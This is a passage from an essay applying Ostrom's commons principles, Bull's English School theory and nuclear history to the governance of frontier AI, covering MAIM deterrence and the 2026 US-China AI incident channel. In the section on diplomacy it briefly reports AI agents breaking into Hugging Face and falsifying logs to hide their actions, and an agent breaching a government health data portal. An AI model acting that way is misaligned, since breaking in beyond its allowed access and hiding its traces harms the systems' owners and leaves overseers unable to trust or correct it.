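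### Covenants and swords in the laboratory

Hobbes held that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this claim experimentally in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. They let some groups make promises, others punish, and others do both.

Eight people played each game. In every round, each had 10 or 25 tokens to divide between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The results that theory predicts fit a formula in which *X* tokens in the shared resource earn the group 18*X* − 0.25*X*² more than they would in the private investment. This surplus is greatest when the group puts in 36 tokens. A player who puts in *x* tokens receives *x*(18 − 0.25*X*) of the surplus and gains by adding more until 18 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x* reaches zero. If all eight players keep adding tokens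 until that point, each puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the group gets only 39 per cent of the greatest possible surplus.

With *n* selfish players, the group gets a share of 4*n*/(*n* + 1)², which falls from 89 per cent for two players to less than 8 per cent for fifty.

The next table gives the average yields for players with 25 tokens, as a share of the best possible yield. Ostrom took the figures from a fuller account of the experiments, which the three researchers published in 1994.

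| Condition | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | |
| One discussion | 55% | |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | |
| Fines, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, after which the group voted to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Unenforced promises worked much better than Hobbes would have expected. Players who could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than players who could do neither, because they fined each other too much. Some seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. Groups that chose their own fines came close to the best possible result and broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for groups that had one discussion and no fines.

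Discussion might have helped simply by letting players work out the best total. Robert Moir tested this by telling players that total, which changed their behaviour for only one round. Making an agreement with each other seems to have mattered more than knowing the best total.

Players who could talk before every round earned 99 per cent of the maximum return when they had 10 tokens each, but 73 per cent when they had 25. Ostrom likened the players with 10 tokens to farmers who cut trees with handsaws and those with 25 to farmers with chainsaws. The more harm each person could do, the greater the temptation to cheat and the less talking helped. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that promises will restrain the owners of very powerful technology.

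The experiments are weaker evidence against the need for a sovereign than they look. A player had to pay a fee to fine someone, but the experimenters collected every fine, and no player could refuse to pay, leave with the tokens or threaten whoever had fined them. The players therefore relied on an authority to enforce their fines. The groups that voted for fines may also have been more cooperative to begin with.

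Outside authority can do harm when it is weak. In a field experiment in Colombia, forest users from five villages played a harvesting game under a rule that capped their harvest, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection. They took more than people from five other villages who had no such rule but could talk to one another. An AI treaty with a strict limit and weak inspection could fail in the same way if signatories came to decide whether to comply based on their chances of being caught.

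### Many centres of decision

Ostrom's eighth principle grew out of an older idea. American metropolitan areas were governed by dozens of overlapping cities, counties and special districts, which reformers called chaos and wanted to merge. In 1961 her husband Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, defended this arrangement as polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision. These centres might still behave as a system if they competed, signed contracts with each other, or took their conflicts to a central body, but it would take research to find out whether they did so in a given city.

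Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied police departments in the 1970s. They found no large, centralized department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. For crime laboratories and radio services, however, a few large providers did better. Similarly, in governing AI, several independent bodies might be good at noticing dangerous conduct, while an expensive task such as testing models for weapons knowledge might suit one or two.

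Polycentric systems can also decay. Michael McGinnis, a colleague of the Ostroms at Indiana University, and others have argued that these systems have built-in weaknesses. Well-organized groups can use their advantages to change the rules further in their favour. Participants tend to make small adjustments even when a problem needs a large one, and the arrangements can become so complicated that nobody can tell who is responsible. A rich AI developer that can send lawyers to every forum would be well placed to benefit from all three weaknesses.

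### What kind of good AI safety is

A pasture can survive some cheating. If five of a hundred herders graze twice their quota of animals, the herd is 5 per cent too large, the other herders fine them, and the grass recovers. Whether AI safety can also tolerate some cheating depends on how the efforts of different actors combine.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that individual contributions can determine how much of a public good everyone gets. In a summation good, the total counts, as when countries cut carbon emissions. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, an imaginary island where each citizen builds the dike along his own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest. In a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies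 similar distinctions to world problems. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but smallpox remained a danger to all until the last country had stopped its spread.

AI safety has parts of each kind. Research on controlling AI systems is close to a best-shot good, since one laboratory could discover a method and publish it. Others would still have to use it, however. Fraud committed with cheap AI tools adds up roughly like pollution. Preventing the release of a system that could cause a catastrophe looks like a weakest-link good.

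People have a better reason to contribute to a weakest-link good than to a summation good. A citizen of Anarchia who neglects his dike floods himself along with his neighbours, so he wants to match their efforts if he expects them to build, as in the stag hunt. If he is too poor to build, they can pay for his stretch, as richer countries helped poorer ones to vaccinate. Careful AI developers could likewise give their safety methods to careless ones. None of this helps against someone who wants the flood or thinks the sea will not rise.

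Catastrophic risk can be spread across many developers or come mostly from one. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 1 per cent, and if one of them doubles its own risk, the total rises only to 1.1 per cent. As long as the risks are small and similar, they add up much like the effects of each cow grazing on a shared pasture. If one developer's risk is instead 10 per cent, the total is about 10.8 per cent, and even if the other nine eliminated their own risk, it would fall only to 10 per cent.

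A commons such as a mountain pasture can survive some cheating because one herder's animals cannot eat all the grass and because the grass grows back. With dangerous AI, a single developer may be able to cause a disaster alone, and the damage may be permanent. How closely AI safety resembles a weakest-link good, where the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected, depends on how much more dangerous the worst developer is than the rest. Nobody has good measurements of that difference.

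### The principles applied to frontier AI

Other writers have applied Ostrom's principles to AI, mostly to address different problems. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates all eight for groups that share data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy. Examples include data cooperatives and publicly funded supercomputers. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies them to AI agents that work inside companies. Neither work is about catastrophic risk, and the aim of sharing AI can conflict with the aim of restraining it. People who share a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) usually want to give more users access, whereas restraining a dangerous model means denying access to most people.

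The verdicts below are judgements about frontier developers as a group, in the autumn of 2026.

| Principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly met | Few organizations can afford to build the most capable systems, but a copied model can reach people outside the group. |
| Fit with local conditions | Partly met | Developers adapt safety rules to their own models. But a firm that slows down bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. |
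| Collective choice | Partly met | Developers write their own policies and help to shape joint promises. Most of the people at risk have no direct say. |
| Monitoring | Partly met | Outside evaluators have begun to work inside two firms, on terms that the firms largely control. |
| Graduated sanctions | Unmet | Developers have no agreed scale of penalties for one another, and little between public criticism and a full race. |
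| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Unmet | Rival developers have no quick forum in which to decide whether one of them has broken a shared rule. |
| A recognized right to organize | Partly met | The American government has encouraged joint promises, but antitrust law could punish firms that agreed to boycott a reckless rival. |
| Nested layers | Partly met | Company rules, national laws and international bodies all exist, with few firm links between them. |

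Frontier AI fully meets none of Ostrom's eight principles and partly meets six. According to Ostrom, fragile institutions tend to have only some of the principles, and failed ones very few. By that measure, self-government among developers would probably be fragile, but the table does not show that it must fail. Developers have one advantage over most herders, because there are so few of them. They differ widely in wealth and in how advanced their models are, but self-government may still work. In one laboratory study, players came close to the best result even though half had three times as many tokens as the others.

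Both unmet principles concern what happens after a breach. Small first penalties make sense only if everyone can survive the first offence, which rules them out for the release of a catastrophic system. They could still work for earlier, lesser offences, such as a developer skipping a required test or reporting an incident late. The first response could be a public notice, followed by closer inspection and then loss of access to new chips.

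Under Törbel's wintering rule, villagers count cows at the start of summer instead of waiting to see how much grass is left at the end. A limit on computing power would work similarly, since chips are easier to count than dangers are to measure. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, as if each cow ate more every year, so developers and governments would have to revise the limit often. If they revised it too slowly, a developer could stay within its quota and still build something ruinous.

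The developers also lack one condition that Ostrom thought important for starting to govern a shared resource. Users of a pasture can see its state and roughly agree on what is wearing it out. But AI researchers disagree about how close any system is to being dangerous, and a firm that thinks the danger is remote will judge that the burden of new rules outweighs their benefit.

### Whether the cases depended on a state

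Critics object that Ostrom's communities governed themselves under a sovereign state that kept bandits off the pasture, enforced property rights and let the villagers' rules stand. Her seventh principle comes close to this point, and she accepted that users in most modern economies rarely govern a resource entirely alone. She wrote that larger governments can supply information, provide courts and back up local penalties. The metropolitan districts of 1961 were also subject to American courts.

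The objection is strong, though history weakens it a little. Törbel's association dates from 1483, more than three centuries before the canton joined the Swiss Confederation in 1815. The villagers had lords and courts of some kind, but those authorities could hardly have policed a high pasture. Ostrom also mentions resources so remote that governments play no part in running them. Some small groups whose members could do each other only limited harm seem to have managed with little state involvement, or occasionally none.

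Rival governments trivially satisfy Ostrom's seventh principle because no higher authority can overturn their agreements, but they also have no higher authority to back those agreements up. In 2002 Ostrom judged that the atmosphere, ocean fisheries and other global commons fit the old theory most closely, in which users who cannot build trust overuse what they share.

Ostrom became more hopeful in her later work on climate change, especially in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). She argued that people need not wait for a global treaty, because action at smaller scales also has local benefits. A household that insulates its roof saves money, and a city that cuts traffic has cleaner air. Trying many policies independently also shows which ones work, while a single global policy might repeat the same mistake everywhere. She admitted that some would free-ride and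 that polluting industries could move to places with laxer rules. She still thought a global agreement was necessary, but argued that it would not be enough without smaller-scale action, which could begin first.

This counters the view that nothing useful can happen before a world authority exists. It is a weaker reply to the objection about states, because households and cities have governments above them, as the villagers did. It applies best to the parts of AI safety where separate efforts add up. A developer that secures its models against theft protects its own business, and governments can learn from one another's testing rules without agreeing on common rules.

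Polycentric governance works much less well for the weakest-link part of the problem. Each tonne of emissions avoided reduces warming, so half the world's cities can remove a useful share of emissions even if the other half do nothing. But if half the world's frontier developers adopt strict controls, their own systems become less likely to cause a catastrophe, while everyone remains exposed to the most reckless of the other developers.

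## The institutions of international society

No higher authority enforces treaties between rival governments, yet most governments keep most of their treaties, protect one another's ambassadors, and in most years respect one another's borders. The English School, a group of scholars that formed in Britain around 1959, explains this by arguing that states can make up a society without a ruler. Bull gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Anarchical Society*. If he is right, Hobbes omitted several alternatives to a sovereign.

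### Systems and societies of states

According to Bull, states form a system when they have enough contact that each has to take the others into account in its plans. They form a society when they also recognize some common interests, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and take part in common institutions. The Ottoman Empire fought, traded and made alliances with European powers for centuries, so it was part of their system, but they did not formally admit it to their society until 1856.

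The people in Hobbes's state of nature form at most a system, in which each watches the others and guesses what they will do. Bull's central claim is that states also form a society, and that this society gives them some order. But Humphreys (2017) stresses in *Bull's political vision* that Bull treated international society as only one element of the states system, alongside the struggle for power and the loyalties and quarrels that cross borders.

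Bull thought every society pursues three elementary goals: some security against violence, confidence that people will keep their promises, and possession stable enough that nobody has to defend everything constantly. States pursue these goals by limiting war, keeping treaties and recognizing one another's territory. For dangerous AI, the same goals would mean that states don't use AI to wreck one another's countries, that they honour any agreement on training or testing, and that their chips, data centres and models are reasonably safe from theft and sabotage.

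Bull ranked the further goals of the society of states, putting its own survival first, then the independence of its members, then peace. Such a society can keep order among its leading members while destroying weaker ones. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, partly to keep any one of them from gaining more than the others.

Bull defines an institution as a set of habits and practices that serve common goals, so it needs no building or staff. He names five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and management by the great powers.

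### The balance of power

Power is in balance when no state is strong enough to dictate to all the others. An ambitious state then has to hold back because the others can combine against it. They have reason to do so whatever they think of one another. From 1701, England, the Dutch Republic and Austria fought France to stop one king from inheriting both the French and Spanish crowns. Under the Peace of Utrecht of 1713, a French prince kept the Spanish throne but gave up his claim to the French one. Britain and Spain wrote into their treaty that its purpose was a just balance of power.

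That settlement took more than ten years of war, which is the usual way the balance of power fails people who want it to bring peace. Bull held that the main purpose of the balance is to stop one power from taking over the whole system, and that states sometimes have to fight for it, so he did not regard such wars as a malfunction. Europe could survive the wars that kept France in check, but if the powers that have to fight are armed with nuclear weapons or dangerous AI, the war that preserves the balance may be the catastrophe that everyone wanted to avoid.

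### Deterrence by sabotage

The most prominent attempt to apply the balance of power to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta. They argue that AI powers already deter one another, in a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

Rivals have reason to stop a state that is about to build an AI system vastly better than anyone else's. If the state loses control of the system, they may perish too, and if it keeps control, they will be at its mercy. They also have the means to stop it, because large data centres are hard to hide and harder to protect. They could begin with spying and move on to secret interference with the project, open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missiles. Burying a data centre would protect it from some of this,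 but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build and would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Saboteurs could also get at it during construction. A state that foresees this should decide that a bid for dominance is not worth starting.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to destroy a country after it attacks, MAIM threatens to make a project fail before it succeeds. The proposal directly challenges premise 5 of the Leviathan argument, because the force that restrains each state belongs to its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Hobbes on premise 4. They reject a voluntary pause because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They also reject a single project that would monopolize advanced AI, because the states outside it would not wait for it to finish.

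Bull distinguished a fortuitous balance, which nobody planned, from a contrived one, which states work to maintain. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM arises by default but that states would have to work to keep it stable. In their view, each side should know in advance which acts will provoke which responses. They also want governments to put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will buy time and push states toward inspection.

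Critics can accept that states would want to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance and still doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. One problem is that states would have to recognize the bid. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a data centre training a system for military dominance looks much like one training a better office assistant. Suppose a state watches 20 large foreign projects, one of which is a real bid. Its spies correctly identify a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an ordinary project 10 per cent of the time. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If the state attacks after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks will hit ordinary projects.

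Inspections would reduce false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies. But the inspected state would have to let the inspectors in, so the arrangement would depend on agreement as well as fear of sabotage.

Timing makes the detection problem worse, because a state that waits for better evidence has less time to use it. If a government needs one month to confirm a breakthrough and two more to decide and strike, it will be too late to stop any project that goes from recognizable to decisive in less than three months. Progress could be that fast if AI systems take over much of the research. To act earlier, the government would have to rely on weaker evidence. Sabotage may also only delay a project whose scientists keep their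 knowledge and backups, so the attacker may have to repeat it.

Attacks on AI projects could also escalate into war. If losing to a rival's AI and fighting a ruinous war are equally bad, a state has reason to attack the rival's project whenever it thinks the project is more likely to ruin it than the attack is to start such a war. A state that puts the danger from the project at 10 per cent and the danger of war at 5 per cent would attack. Ten separate attacks, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, would have about a 40 per cent chance of starting at least one. MAIM is therefore safe only if states rarely have to carry out their threat to attack, and they will have to carry it out often if they keep misjudging one another's projects.

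Secrecy also works against deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also value covert methods that leave few traces, because these cause less diplomatic damage. A victim who never learns of an attack isn't deterred by it. And since training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, a state that expects sabotage may mistake a faulty cooling system for an attack and retaliate against someone who did nothing.

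These objections show that MAIM is too weak to rely on alone, though a government might still hesitate before announcing a race for supremacy. At best, MAIM discourages large, visible projects long enough for states to agree on something better.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the leading state reassure its rivals. It notes that it is unclear whether AI could ever give one country a decisive advantage, and that scholars differ greatly over how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. A rival deciding whether to attack the United States must estimate how likely it is that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it first, and that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival puts these probabilities at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each conditional on the ones before,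 the combined probability is 10 per cent. If reassurance cuts the last figure to 20 per cent, the combined probability falls to 4 per cent. That is below the 5 per cent risk of war in the example above, so the rival no longer has reason to strike.

However, reassurance has to survive changes in both power and intentions. A country's keeping a promise while others can punish it is little evidence of what it will do once they can't. Its leaders may also change, or the same leaders may want more once they can get more. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it very difficult for the United States to overpower its rivals even if it wanted to. The strongest of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

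### International law

States obey international law partly because it lets them predict one another's behavior, and partly because they fear retaliation and a bad reputation, as ranchers and traders do. Courts can help if both sides accept them. During the American Civil War, a shipyard at Birkenhead, England, built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the ship captured or burned dozens of Union merchant ships. The United States held Britain responsible for letting it sail. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1872 a tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars, which it did even though it had the strongest navy in the world.

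A private firm built the *Alabama*, which did damage abroad, and a government's liability depended on whether it had taken enough care to prevent this. The same question now arises for AI. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breached a government health data portal. Under the reasoning applied in 1872, Australia could ask whether the United States had done enough to prevent the breach. Lawyers dispute how far such a duty applies to computer networks, and no treaty between the leading AI powers settles the question. A rule that held governments responsible for their AI developers would give governments a reason to supervise them, even without a world authority.

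International law usually fails when a strong state thinks something vital is at stake. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. In August 1914 Germany, which had inherited Prussia's signature, invaded Belgium on its way to France, and its chancellor dismissed the treaty as a scrap of paper. The treaty did not stop the invasion, though it helped bring Britain into the war against Germany. A government that believed it was months away from a decisive lead in AI might make the same calculation as Germany.

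Bull also recognized that the balance of power and the law can conflict. Balancing may call for a preventive attack, which the law forbids. MAIM has this problem on every rung above spying, since each involves a threat to damage another state's property in peacetime. A state that carried out such a threat would protect the balance but weaken the rule of stable possession, and other states would remember the precedent.

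Current politics gives little reason to expect much new law soon. President Trump told leaders at November's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

### Diplomacy and the AI incident channel

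Diplomats carry messages, negotiate agreements, find out what other governments think, and ease tensions. They also keep small accidents from turning into large ones. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear, forbade them to aim their guns at each other in mock attacks, and required officers from the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. By most accounts, dangerous encounters became less common, even though neither navy had to give up any ships.

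A line of communication works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic coast, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Governments that are angry or afraid of looking weak often stop talking when they most need to.

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI had a poor start. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces it to a 2023 summit in California, where the two sides discussed an emergency channel. A large American delegation went to Switzerland the following year to pursue the idea. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegates dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned to American limits on chip exports. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control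 of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then let the talks lapse, but revived the idea in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals by its ability to break into computer systems.

The first round of the new dialogue took place during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described it as candid and constructive. Xi visited Washington later that month. In statements published after the visit and quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House used the term "Super Intelligence" throughout its statement, while Beijing used "AI".

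The channel could help with a danger that MAIM makes worse. If American AI agents accidentally got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. If the target had been a power company in Shanghai, the Chinese government would have wanted a quick, believable explanation.

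The two governments have yet to settle most of the details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because a government can only pass on incidents it knows about. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The governments also have to decide who will answer, and how to explain an incident without revealing secrets about the system that caused it.

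UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that the governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round and were preparing it through the channel used for their trade talks. China's vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had led the September round. This arrangement involves senior officials, but it also exposes the dialogue to any dispute over tariffs or chips. The two countries' trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

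Such a channel is useful after something has gone wrong and before anybody has retaliated. It does not restrict what either country builds, so it does not protect against an irreversible first accident. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has said he expects them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. If that led to common tests, the dialogue would start to address the causes of accidents. Chris McGuire, a former official of the National Security Council, is more doubtful. He told a panel that the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship can bear, and argued that China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up.

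### War

Bull counted war among the institutions that produce order because states have tried both to confine it and to use it for common purposes. They confine it by denying private groups the right to wage it, protecting neutral countries and prisoners, and limiting the causes for which a state may fight. They use it to enforce rules when nothing else will work. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, for example, the United Nations Security Council authorized member states to use force. A coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year and stopped well short of Baghdad.

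War often fails as an instrument of order because the states that wage it misjudge the facts or present their own aims as common ones. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned out not to have. They had satellite photographs, defectors' reports and the findings of more than seven years of inspections. A government deciding whether to bomb a data centre would probably know less about the program inside it, and would have less time to find out.

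In the case of AI, a state that struck a runaway project would be enforcing a common interest, or would claim to be. States are also trying to limit war, as in the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent announced the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This goes further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons.

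The understanding is thin, however. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control without mentioning limits on weapons. It is also unclear how much human involvement the understanding would require. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or only approve an operation at the start and leave the rest to machines. The pressure of combat favours the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

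### Management by the great powers

For Bull, great powers have large armies and also special rights and duties that other states accept. They contribute to order by preserving the balance of power and containing crises among themselves, and by using their superior strength to settle matters among other states. After Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, ministers of the five great powers met in London, recognized the new state and made it neutral. They averted a European war and imposed the terms on both the Dutch and the Belgians. The Belgians had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg.

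Alexander Astrov, in an essay for E-International Relations, traces the word "management" to the Congress of Vienna, which rebuilt Europe after Napoleon. Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, recommended that the great powers consult the smaller states politely while keeping "the power by concert and management" in their own hands. Astrov argues that great-power management is less distinct than Bull's other institutions, because great powers' management of one another is just balancing power and their management of smaller states just reflects their greater strength.

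A committee of great powers begins to look like a sovereign to smaller countries, which matters for the Leviathan argument. Ian Clark, a later member of the English School, treats such a group as close to a sovereign because its members need only one another's consent. If the United States and China agreed to police dangerous AI everywhere, Brazil or Kenya might notice little difference between that arrangement and a single controller. There would still be anarchy between the two powers, and each could check the other. That lowers the risk of tyranny by one government, but smaller countries would still be exposed if the two agreed to act at their expense.

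*Great power management in international society* (Cui and Buzan, 2016) traces great power management from the eighteenth century to the present and finds that its functions have spread from traditional military security to non-traditional threats such as epidemics, financial crises and climate change. It also argues that the great powers need others to regard their management as legitimate, and that the grounds of legitimacy are changing. An AI system that escapes control resembles the newer threats because it acts for no state and all the great powers can lose to it. A race for military advantage is a traditional security problem. The American and Chinese governments have to deal with both in the same talks, so each will suspect the other of using safety proposals to gain an advantage in the race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that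 Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Legitimacy looks hard to achieve at present. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes how the United States and China are each gathering their own group of states. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, has 26 signatories. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026, has 37 members, most of them poorer countries. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the American government tightened its limits on advanced chips again and extended them to computing power that Chinese users rent abroad. Such tactics are normal in a contest between great powers, but they are poor preparation for managing a common danger.

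### Bull's worry about decline

Bull defended international society without assuming it would last. Humphreys argues that its possible decline was the chief concern of *The Anarchical Society*. Bull wrote in 1977 that international society had "only a precarious foothold", and blamed ideological division, the revolt of non-Western peoples against Western dominance, and the spread of the states system beyond Europe, whose culture had supported its rules. He thought the best hope for order was to halt the decline of international society by widening the consensus that supported it, so that it reflected the interests of more than its founders.

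The evidence from 2026 may show that decline continuing. The two leading AI powers have made almost none of their understandings binding, and they are building rival groups. They share so little vocabulary that they don't use the same word for the technology. If common rules separate a society from a mere system, relations over AI are still mostly a system.

There is also evidence on the other side. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI while their officials fought over chips. Smaller states have not sided with one power or the other. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to hold its own AI talks with China days after signing a declaration on supply chains with nine other members of Pax Silica. When Bull wrote, the society he described had survived thirty years of Cold War between governments that each hoped the other's system would disappear. A society that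 thin could support agreements on warships and spheres of influence because each side could see whether the other was complying.

Compliance with many of the restraints that dangerous AI requires would be hard to verify. A channel for reporting incidents needs little trust, because a government that receives a false report loses only some time. Limits on training, however, would require inspectors inside laboratories that rival governments regard as military assets. Bull's institutions have seldom supported such intrusive inspection between rivals, and the main exceptions concern nuclear weapons.

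## Nuclear restraint without a world state

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The great powers have not fought a general war with one another since then either, although by Bostrom's account there were 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. No world government brought about this restraint, so it is the best evidence that rivals can hold back from using a technology that could destroy them all.

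In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a United Nations commission, proposed a nuclear Leviathan, an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the authority was working. Anyone who believed premise 5 of the Leviathan argument in 1946 should have expected a nuclear war within a few decades.

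### Three facts to explain

Peace among the great powers, the non-use of nuclear weapons and the small number of nuclear states may have different causes. The United States could have stayed at peace with the Soviet Union and still dropped atomic bombs on North Vietnam. The nuclear powers could also have fought a third world war with conventional weapons, much as the armies in Europe fought the second largely without using their poison gas. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s.

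The great-power peace was incomplete. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, Soviet pilots secretly joined in, and Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. Wars that the superpowers supplied with money and weapons killed millions of people elsewhere, so the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the period, "the long peace", fits the United States and the Soviet Union much better than it fits Vietnam.

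### Deterrence, two superpowers, taboo, fashion or luck

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, attributed nuclear restraint to deterrence. An attack on a nuclear state makes sense only if the expected gain exceeds *rL*, where *r* is the chance of nuclear retaliation and *L* is the loss it would cause. If losing several cities would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to rule out the attack. Waltz concluded in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a slow spread of the bomb to more countries would make the world safer.

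His theory predicts that nuclear states will avoid major war with each other. India and Pakistan fit it loosely. They fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but confined the fighting to one stretch of mountains. The theory does not predict restraint towards countries that cannot retaliate. Yet when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, apparently confident that Britain would not use its nuclear weapons, Britain did not use them.

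Gaddis, in a 1986 essay also called *The Long Peace*, thought deterrence was only part of the explanation. With two superpowers, each had only one serious rival to watch, and from the 1960s they could count each other's missiles by satellite. He also described unwritten rules that both sides came to follow against fighting each other directly, seriously interfering in each other's spheres of influence, or trying to bring down each other's leaders. If having two superpowers mattered most, the danger should have grown after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and as China rose. No great-power war has followed, which counts somewhat against that part of his explanation. The unwritten rules may have lasted beyond the two-superpower arrangement that produced them.

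Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that officials came to see nuclear use as something civilized countries do not do, however useful it might be. Minutes from 1953 record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them. A taboo should protect even enemies who cannot retaliate, and the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam rather than use nuclear weapons there. But North Vietnam had two nuclear-armed allies, so deterrence could also explain that restraint. T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) proposes a tradition weaker than a taboo, in which leaders hold back because they fear for their reputation and do not want to set a precedent.

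John Mueller, another American political scientist, thinks nuclear weapons made little difference. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) he argued that war between developed countries was going out of fashion, as duelling and slavery had. He thought the winners of the Second World War already knew how destructive another such war would be and were satisfied with what they had. He expects rich countries without nuclear weapons to avoid major war too, and most have. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that not every country has given up war, though Ukraine is not a great power.

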